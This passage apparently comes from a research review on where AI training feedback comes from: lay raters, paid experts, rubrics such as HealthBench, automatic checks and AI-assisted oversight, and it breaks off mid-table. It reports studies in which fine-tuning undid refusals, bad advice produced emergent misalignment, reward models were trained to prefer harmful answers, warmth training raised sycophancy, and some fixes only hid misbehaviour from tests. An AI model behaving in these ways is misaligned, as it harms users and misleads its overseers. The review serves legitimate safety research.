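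*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for mathematics, using feedback simulated by GPT-5 nano. A model trained on casual, user-style comments scored 5.8 points higher than the original model and 2.5 points lower than one trained on comments in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5 nano wrote both kinds of comment together, so the simulated user knew as much as the reviewer, and the comparison tests phrasing rather than expertise.

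### Estimating which users to trust

If some users choose carefully and others click at random, a company could keep only the careful ones' ratings. It cannot easily test users on questions with known answers, as Snow and colleagues did with crowdworkers, because users bring their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this for cases where ChatGPT or a similar product shows two answers and asks which is better. The company takes one answer from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. A careful user should pick A more often than not, and a careless one about half the time:

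P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often people in general would prefer A's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Nobody can observe η directly, so Cai and Li estimate it with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users and uses their choices to calculate how attentive each user probably is. It then revises the guess to fit those results and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

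Suppose half of all users are fully attentive and pick A with probability μ = 0.7, while the other half click at random. A user who picks A in 14 of 20 comparisons then has an 84% chance of being attentive, and one who picks it in 10 of 20 has a 15% chance. The estimate is much less certain after only five comparisons. A user who picks A in four of the five has a 70% chance of being attentive, and many users will never rate even five pairs.

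The company also has to get μ from another source, because a user who picks A 60% of the time could be paying full attention if μ is 0.6 or very little if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate μ. Their main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user would look careless if both models answered their questions equally well.

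They report that filtering ratings this way improved the models trained on them. But the method uses only how often each user picks each model, not what the answers contain, so it can detect carelessness but not ignorance. Suppose most people prefer A because it is more flattering, and a doctor who notices its errors picks it in only 6 of 20 comparisons. With the numbers above, the method would estimate a less than 1% chance that the doctor is attentive and discard the doctor's ratings. If doctors who mostly preferred B had labelled the examples used to set μ, the method would keep this doctor's ratings and discard those of the people who preferred A.

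## Fine-tuning by people who cannot check their own training data

Besides rating answers for AI companies, lay people can train models themselves. A clinic that wants a chatbot for its patients, or a hobbyist with a powerful graphics card, can fine-tune an existing model on a few hundred or a few thousand example answers. The model learns to imitate those answers, and the person who picks them may be unable to tell which are wrong. Wrong answers can affect the model's behavior well beyond their subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. That advice was wrong on purpose, and there is much less evidence on the effects of honest mistakes.

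### What the customer supplies and can check

Each training example consists of a question and the answer the model should give, usually preceded by a standing instruction. Companies such as OpenAI accept a file of examples, train a private copy of the model on it and let the customer use the copy online. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. The only adjustable setting was the number of passes through the file, and training on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Customers can train an open model such as Llama themselves.

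Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(answer | instruction, question)

where p is the probability the model gives to the example's answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. An answer with the wrong dose counts exactly as much as one with the right dose.

A lay customer can read the training data and delete answers that are rude, garbled or off the subject, but finding a wrong dose or a repealed law takes knowledge of the field. Judging the trained model's replies to test questions takes the same knowledge. Measuring how well the model predicts held-back examples doesn't reveal the errors either, because those examples contain the same kinds of error as the rest, so a model that has learned the errors gets a good score.

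### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can damage a model even when nothing in the training data is wrong. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 requests that AI companies' rules prohibit and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The table shows the share of replies that received the highest score for harm, before and after one pass through the data.

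| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's safety training, and takes no further precautions. An experienced teacher could make the same mistake, since the training examples would all look fine.

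Deliberate misuse took far less data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but taught the model to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", raised the share from 0% to 87.3%.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the model's parameters, which would make it easy for later fine-tuning to undo. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning models that process sound on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%, although the researchers had selected the recordings to produce a worst case.

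Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals into the Alpaca training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of very harmful replies from about 32% to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the share before fine-tuning.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

A model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 answers that contained insecure code.

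*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent, so a customer could not have recognised the problem by looking for garbled text.

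Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 general prompts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

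Wrong advice on any of the eight subjects misaligned the model to a similar degree, but correct advice did not. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly reported misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that risky financial advice raised the rate in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 41%. Researchers choose test prompts that are likely to bring out bad behaviour, so ordinary users would probably see it less often. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing only the format of the training prompts could greatly alter the effect.

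Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters in the model's original training text. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. A model imitating such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the pattern, which also affects answers on other subjects.

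*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model to contradict what it already treats as true can misalign it. If so, a customer's mistake in the training data should cause less misalignment when the model already makes the same mistake, though the model would still repeat it.

### Subtle errors and the share of wrong answers

The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Training on the subtly wrong answers, which contained more technical detail, led to slightly more misalignment on average. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because the researchers classed absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers. Even so, errors that a lay reader is likely to miss appear to be about as harmful as obvious ones.

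Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000 to find out how many wrong ones cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. At 5%, both kinds of model still scored zero for misalignment, although the pattern linked to dubious characters was already more active. The researchers warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because other studies have changed models' behaviour by planting much smaller shares of bad data.

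The share of wrong answers may matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on wrong career advice. About 300 randomly chosen examples misaligned it slightly more than the full 5,900 did. In Wang's mixtures, 300 wrong answers among 5,700 correct ones had not been enough to cause misalignment, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and graders. Some wrong answers also did much more damage than others, with the rate of misaligned answers ranging from about 20% to 60% depending on which 300 examples the researchers selected.

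Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of wrong answers, but their results and conclusion conflict. In the results, they report noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers are wrong, while in the conclusion they warn of a dramatic drop in safety at 10%. Two of the three researchers worked for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data.

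Suppose a quarter of a customer's 6,000 health answers are wrong. The lay rater in the first section's example, who spots 40% of errors, would remove 600 wrong answers and leave 900 among the remaining 5,400, or 17%. An expert who spots 90% would leave 3%. Wang's results showed a visible effect at 25% but not at 5%, so they do not establish whether 17% is enough to misalign a model.

Software can do some of this checking. Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, almost perfectly separated good advice from bad in an even mixture of the two. It might do worse on honest mistakes that do not look harmful.

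Predicting how a dataset will change a model is hard. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed leading AI models 100 examples from a dataset and asked whether training on it would make a particular fault, such as deception, more common. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 49% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. A system that combined an AI's reading of the data with results from earlier training runs reached 70%.

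Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. A customer could therefore use reliable examples from another subject, although the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the problem. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some remedies only hide the misalignment, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

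### Deliberate errors and honest mistakes

All these datasets of bad advice were deliberately wrong, and the researchers usually trained on wrong answers alone. A lay person's dataset would probably contain scattered mistakes among many correct answers, so these results give only a rough upper bound on the risk from lay mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested data closer to honest mistakes by training GPT-4o on human-written material, including insecure code from public software and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they had also become partly incoherent, and training on correct human-written material had a similar effect. Among the models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The pattern linked to dubious characters was also not very active.

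This is the best evidence so far that ordinary human error does not make a model malicious. But the material included no medical or legal advice from lay people, and the researchers do not rule out that other human data could make a model malicious. Even a model that is not malicious can learn a wrong dose, which may harm a patient who follows its advice.

### Reward models trained to prefer bad advice

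The same kind of training can reverse a reward model's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two leading open reward models on 1,000 preference pairs from either medicine or finance, labelling the harmful answer as better in every pair. They tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different AI model. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model preferred the harmful answer. The last column is for a control version trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as better.

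| Field tested | Original | Trained on bad medical advice | Trained on bad financial advice | Trained on politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Financial | 0% | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Legal | 0% | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Relationships | 0% | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| All eight fields | 0% | 88% | 98% | 10% |

Anyone who downloaded these reward models might not have noticed the reversal from a standard test. The overall score fell only from about 84% to 79%, still higher than the unmodified score of the other reward model in the study. The reversal was also weaker on general questions that did not ask for advice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Given pairs of answers to these questions, the reward model chose the harmful one 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

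The politeness result occurred even though none of that version's training examples favoured harmful advice. The politer answers tended to be less specific, and the harmful answers in the test tended to be more reassuring, which may partly explain the result. Politeness training also reduced the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from 37 points of reward to 3. The harmful data narrowed this lead in much the same way before reversing it. Puri and Prakash have not established that the reversal depends on this narrowing.

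Lay raters could plausibly make some of the wrong choices in the training data. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. Both answers correctly suggest a febrile seizure, but the harmful one says emergency care is usually unnecessary, while the sound one says a medical professional should see the child that day. However, every label in the training data was reversed, whereas even the weakest rater in the worked example preferred the wrong answer only 56% of the time.

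Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against the altered reward models, so the damage to such a model remains a prediction. OpenAI's o3-mini also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong advice, which makes the prediction more plausible.

### Training for warmth

A customer may also fine-tune a model just to make it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this kind of fine-tuning on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer without changing their content. They checked 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals. Unlike OpenAI's April 2025 update, this training used no ratings from users.

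After two passes through the data, the models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. The average increase, shown in the table, was larger when the researchers added a remark about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

| Question | Increase in errors, percentage points |
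|---|---|
| No added remark | 7.4 |
| User says they are sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether fine-tuning itself caused the increase in errors. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only lowered the average increase in errors to 7.0 points. Warmth is probably the cause, but this isn't proven, because the warm and cold styles may differ in other ways.

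Someone who checked the training examples for factual errors might have found none, since the rewriting was meant to preserve the facts. Standard tests would not have revealed much either, because four of the five warm models did about as well as before on broad knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers had deliberately included refusals in the training data, which may have prevented the damage that Qi and colleagues observed.

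Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations they did not test. Models may learn from human conversation that kind people avoid contradicting others, or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors in some cases, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Similarly, adding a user's profile to the prompt increased inappropriate agreement in the Meta study.

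## Experts, written criteria and automatic checks in place of lay raters

A developer who worries that lay raters miss errors can pay experts to judge the answers instead, and AI companies now do this on a large scale. They also have experts write down what a good answer must contain, and they train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. These methods catch many errors that lay raters miss. But experts disagree and make mistakes too, and most professional work has no automatic check.

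### Choosing annotators in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI compared their choices with those of its own researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The test did not measure knowledge of medicine, law or any other field. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank each set of answers. When several contractors rated the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time.

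This kind of test compares annotators' labels with the developers' own. Coyne associates it with extension, where annotators apply the developers' judgement to new cases. The test suits questions of tone and company policy, but researchers who know little about blood thinners cannot use their own labels to find contractors who know more.

Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their writing, and did not filter them by the quality of their ratings. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suspected that crowdworkers who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. It is unclear who was right when they disagreed, because the researchers were not specialists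 in most of the subjects either.

### The market for professional judgement

Developers have since turned to professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is an average of about $133 each. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) reports that Mercor has advertised for a physicist specialising in general relativity and a doctor with primary care experience in Rwanda. A competitor, Handshake, said its annualised revenue passed $1 billion in April 2026, up from $550 million at the start of the year.

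Pay for expert raters varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, found that on 4 December 2026 platforms were advertising rates from $24 to $300 an hour to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance. A company describing its data may call people at both ends of that range experts, but their qualifications probably differ.

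In China, Alibaba and ByteDance run their own platforms for this work. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Rest of World, which interviewed people who did the work. They typically earned 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) for a task that could take several hours. After her day job, an architect in Shenzhen showed a model how to write building proposals. ByteDance's platform, Xpert, says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts, but nobody has audited that figure.

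Some people who do specialist AI training work in China are just starting their careers. China Daily (2025) describes a 23-year-old finance graduate who trains AI to reason like a subject expert. Yicai Global's *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment* mentions chemical data annotators who earn 13,000 yuan a month after a training course. These workers may know far more than a typical crowdworker, but a developer who buys their labels cannot assume they would catch what an experienced professional would.

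The terms of the work can also undermine expertise. Both Chinese platforms reserve the right not to pay for work they reject. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that Chinese platforms often pay only after checking the work, whereas US ones generally pay when workers submit it. If the person checking knows less than the contributor, the safest way to get paid is to write what the checker expects. Short time limits can also make expertise less useful. Human Resources Director relays a *Guardian* report that one person who rated Google's AI answers through a contractor had the time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words cut from 30 minutes to 15. A specialist with 15 minutes may do no better than the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

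### What scientists' ratings add

Expert ratings are worth paying for only if they contain information that general preference data lack. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested this with research ideas. They took 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine, and had AI models propose hypotheses about the problem each paper addressed. They asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate five of these hypotheses each for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would adopt them. The 6,749 scientists who took part spent an average of 15 minutes each.

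The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them with the Bradley-Terry formula. They added a term that raised the target difference in reward when a scientist's two ratings were further apart. The table shows how often each model picked the idea the scientist had rated higher, on pairs left out of training.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
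|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| AI judge with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The general reward model was one of the three highest-ranked on a public leaderboard, yet it did little better than guessing. The AI judge rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, so its ratings barely distinguished between them. General preference data evidently contain little about what a biologist considers new or feasible, and about 25,000 sets of expert ratings were enough to teach a fairly small model part of it. However, the trained models were trained on other ratings from the same survey, so some of their advantage may come from learning which phrasings put scientists off.

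The model trained on expert feedback reached only 62% to 69% accuracy, partly because the test was hard. The researchers kept only pairs of ideas that were next to each other in a scientist's ranking of five, such as the second and third, and left out easier comparisons, such as the best and worst.

Experts also disagree too much for anyone to predict them reliably. As a yardstick, Bao and colleagues analysed 26,731 conference submissions and found that two peer reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Suppose that one paper really is better and that each reviewer independently recognises it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

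q² + (1 − q)² = 0.61

which gives q ≈ 0.73. A perfect model that always knew the better paper would still match a single reviewer only 73% of the time. If biologists judging ideas are about as consistent as reviewers judging papers, a score of 69% is close to the ceiling. The comparison is loose, because no second biologist rated the same ideas, and the study therefore cannot show whether the model predicts a biologist better than a colleague would.

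Some of what the model learns from experts is bias. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. They considered these ideas more probable and more feasible, but less novel. Familiar ideas may be more likely to work, since these scientists had spent months on the problem. But a model trained on such ratings will tend to produce ideas that match what scientists already think. The lay raters in earlier sections showed a similar bias when they favoured answers that agreed with the user.

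### Grading against written criteria

Experts can also write down what a good answer needs, instead of choosing between two answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from 凤凰网, describes how this works at Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. According to the article, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because models trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough.

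OpenAI's HealthBench, which it released in May 2025, is the best-known public example. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

points earned / total of all the positive points

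In an invented example, someone reports a sudden, severe headache. A physician writing criteria for the reply might give 10 points for telling the person to get emergency care, 4 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting they wait a few days. Out of 17 available points, a clear, soothing reply that advises waiting scores 3 − 8, or −0.29 as a fraction of the total, while a blunt reply that only tells the person to go to hospital scores 10, or 0.59. A lay rater comparing the two might well prefer the soothing one.

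Only the physician who writes the criteria needs medical knowledge. A layperson can then check whether a reply recommends emergency care. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on whether replies met a set of widely applicable criteria about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. HealthBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of score as a training reward, in place of a reward model fitted to preferences.

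Written criteria cover only what their author thought of. A medical reply could score well for recommending emergency care, asking about symptoms and using plain language, even if it also gave a dangerous painkiller dose that no criterion covers. If a model trained on such scores learns to include everything that criteria usually reward, its answers may grow longer without getting better.

Experts may not be able to say what they value. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine computing specialists who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They adjusted a small Llama model to imitate each specialist. Adding the specialist's own description of how they scored made the model's predictions less accurate for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points. Scores that depended on the proposal's content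 were easier to predict than scores that depended on outside knowledge or values.

The specialists wrote their descriptions after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. A stronger model might also have made better use of their advice. The study's criteria applied to every proposal, whereas HealthBench's physicians could write criteria for a single conversation, such as "recommends emergency care", which leave less to interpret.

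Most kinds of work have no public criteria. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public tests of AI agents covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs, or about 5%. Only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations had a task with at least five test questions. Mercor sells data to fill such gaps, so it has a reason to emphasise them. It also could not count AI companies' private tests.

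### Answers that a computer can check

For some problems, developers need no rater. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning with two simple rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for setting out the response in the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model because it expected the language model to exploit one.

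Neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects an automatic check. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model trained with an answer key was more accurate than the one trained with an AI judge.

But an automatic check has to measure the right thing, and the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did not. Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked, as the weak arguments from their control model for reading showed.

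A program cannot check whether an explanation was clear, whether a reply was kind, or whether the user asked the wrong question. Training on checkable answers can also make a model more sycophantic, as Yang and colleagues found with OLMo 3.

A program can check answers to some questions in medicine and law, such as the maximum dose of a drug or the deadline for an appeal. But somebody has to establish the correct answer first, and it can depend on the patient's kidney function or the date of a court order. A program usually can't check a decision about whether to settle a case or operate on an elderly patient, even afterwards, because nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

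### Experts who disagree

Experts who see the same facts may still prefer different things. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 73 software engineers pairs of short Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as number of comments or efficiency. Three engineers rated each of the 2,944 pairs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

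Any two engineers' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if each had pressed one of the six buttons at random. On comments the average difference was 1.93, so one engineer's opinion was almost no help in predicting another's. The engineers had all passed a test that required them to spot such differences, so their disagreement did not come from failing to notice the comments.

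Training can turn this kind of disagreement into a fixed rule. In one example, one engineer strongly preferred a heavily commented program and two preferred a sparsely commented one. If two-thirds of experts prefer sparse comments and the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the formulas in the first section imply that the trained model writes sparse comments 67% of the time when τ is 1 and 99.9% of the time when τ is 0.1. At the lower value, the other third of experts almost never get the heavy comments they prefer. A developer could avoid this by leaving such preferences out of the training data and letting users state their own.

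Disagreement about efficiency was only slightly smaller, at 1.67 points. Efficiency involves facts that raters can get right or wrong, but the engineers could reasonably weigh those facts differently. Some cared about a program's worst-case performance, while GPT-5, which rated the same pairs, sometimes gave the higher rating to the program with the better average. Either choice could be right, depending on what the program is for.

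### Experts who are wrong

Experts can be wrong even on factual questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a test for AI models, made up of about 2,500 very hard questions written by academics and other experts. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, audited the text-only questions in biology and chemistry, using an AI agent to search the scientific literature and human experts to check a sample of the results. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it may not be a gas. The exam's own team later reviewed the questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers.

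The selection method probably made this worse. The organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a model that answers correctly is always marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models fail all of those and 10% of the rest. Of the questions that pass the filter, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about a third, will have a wrong official answer. Reviewers could have caught many of these errors, but their instructions did not require them to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

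A developer faces the same problem when it pays experts to find questions that a model cannot answer and then trains on the experts' answers. As models improve, more of their apparent failures will be the experts' mistakes. Knowing the source of an answer can also bias experts, as it apparently did the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study when they knew that an AI had written it.

Coyne's framework implies that experts have no special authority on what other people want. A physician who knows the right dose has no special insight into how much detail a worried parent wants or whether a joke would help. On these questions, a panel of physicians is a small and unrepresentative sample of the public. A company that replaced all its lay raters with professionals could end up with a model that writes for professionals and serves beginners worse, such as those who need a comment on every line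 of code.

### Learning whom to trust

Since experts know some subjects better than others, a developer would ideally send each question to the person best placed to answer it, or at least give that person's rating more weight. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this into the Bradley-Terry formula by adding a number, β, for the rater's expertise on the particular comparison:

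P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's true reward is two points higher than B's, a rater with a β of 1 picks A 88% of the time, one with a β of 0.2 picks it 60% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. A doctor might have a high β for a question about asthma and a low one for a question about tax.

The researchers tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated teachers each judged certain situations well and others badly. When the software chose a teacher at random for each comparison, the trained system averaged 396 out of 1,000 at balancing and 259 at walking. When it always chose the most expert teacher, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The gain at balancing is less certain because those scores varied widely between the five runs.

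Some comparisons had no good teacher because the two examples belonged to different specialists' areas. Similarly, neither a lawyer nor a doctor would be well placed to compare two answers about a workplace injury if one were mostly about compensation and the other mostly about treatment. Choosing pairs of similar examples helped slightly on the walking task but hurt performance on the balancing task, perhaps because the reward model learned less from similar examples.

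The experiment's weakness is that the researchers gave the software each teacher's level of expertise, β. For real raters, β would have to be estimated, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman left that problem to others.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate something similar from the ratings themselves. They replace β with a trust value for each rater, which the software learns at the same time as the reward. The value rises for raters who tend to agree with the reward learned so far and moves towards zero for those whose choices look random. Raters who consistently disagree get a negative value, so the software reverses their choices and learns from them too. Unlike Snow and colleagues' weights for crowdworkers, these values do not require expert-labelled items, and raters need not judge the same pairs. On four simulated robot-control tasks, the method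 learned good behaviour from a mixture of reliable and unreliable raters where the standard method failed.

The method assigns each person a single trust value, which doesn't vary by question. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier method by Czempin and colleagues that lets expertise vary with context, but it assumes nobody is systematically wrong and needs a trusted set of ratings to choose the final model. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) explores a simpler approach, which keeps the novices' data and labels training examples by whether an expert or a novice produced them. The researchers expected this to help most when expert data were scarce.

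Learning trust from agreement has a more serious problem when most raters are lay people. If every reward and every trust value changed sign, the formula would predict the same choices, so no one can tell from the ratings alone which version is right. To choose between them, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone, so the majority determines which version is learned. In their simulations, this worked about 99% of the time when most raters were reliable.

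The software would fail with the weaker lay raters from the first section, who preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one 56% of the time. If nine of them were grouped with an expert who makes that mistake 8% of the time, 51% of the group's choices in such comparisons would favor the wrong answer. If the software saw only comparisons like these, it would learn to reward the wrong answer, trust the nine and reverse the expert's choices. Including some questions whose answers specialists have carefully established would give it another way to work out whose choices to trust and whose to reverse, though somebody would still have to pay those specialists and check their answers.

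## Non-experts who judge with help from AI

Lay raters who cannot check an answer alone may be able to check it with help from an AI system, which can find the relevant passage, argue against the answer, list its faults or break a large question into small ones. If such help works, developers can get better ratings without hiring an expert for every question. AI help made people more accurate in some experiments, but in others they were no more accurate than if they had trusted the model they were judging.

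### A test with experts kept out until the end

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to find out which kinds of help work. Cotra started from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained on a great deal of medical text. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how anyone could tell whether they had succeeded.

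Cotra's test is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts train or question the model by any method that doesn't draw on experts, and stop when they are satisfied. The experts then check the result. A method that brings non-experts close to what experts would have achieved might also work on problems that no expert can judge.

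One reader of the proposal compared the non-experts to a business owner who knows what a contract is for but hires a lawyer, who knows the law, to write it. The reader still expected that an owner who was also a lawyer would get a much better contract, and pointed out that people have had this problem for centuries without solving it. Cotra agreed that answers that only look good are a major danger, and that no data from experts should enter the training.

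### The first sandwiching experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported the first test, run at Anthropic with a chatbot that is long outdated. Participants could ask the chatbot anything while they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, but the chatbot had the full text.

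| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
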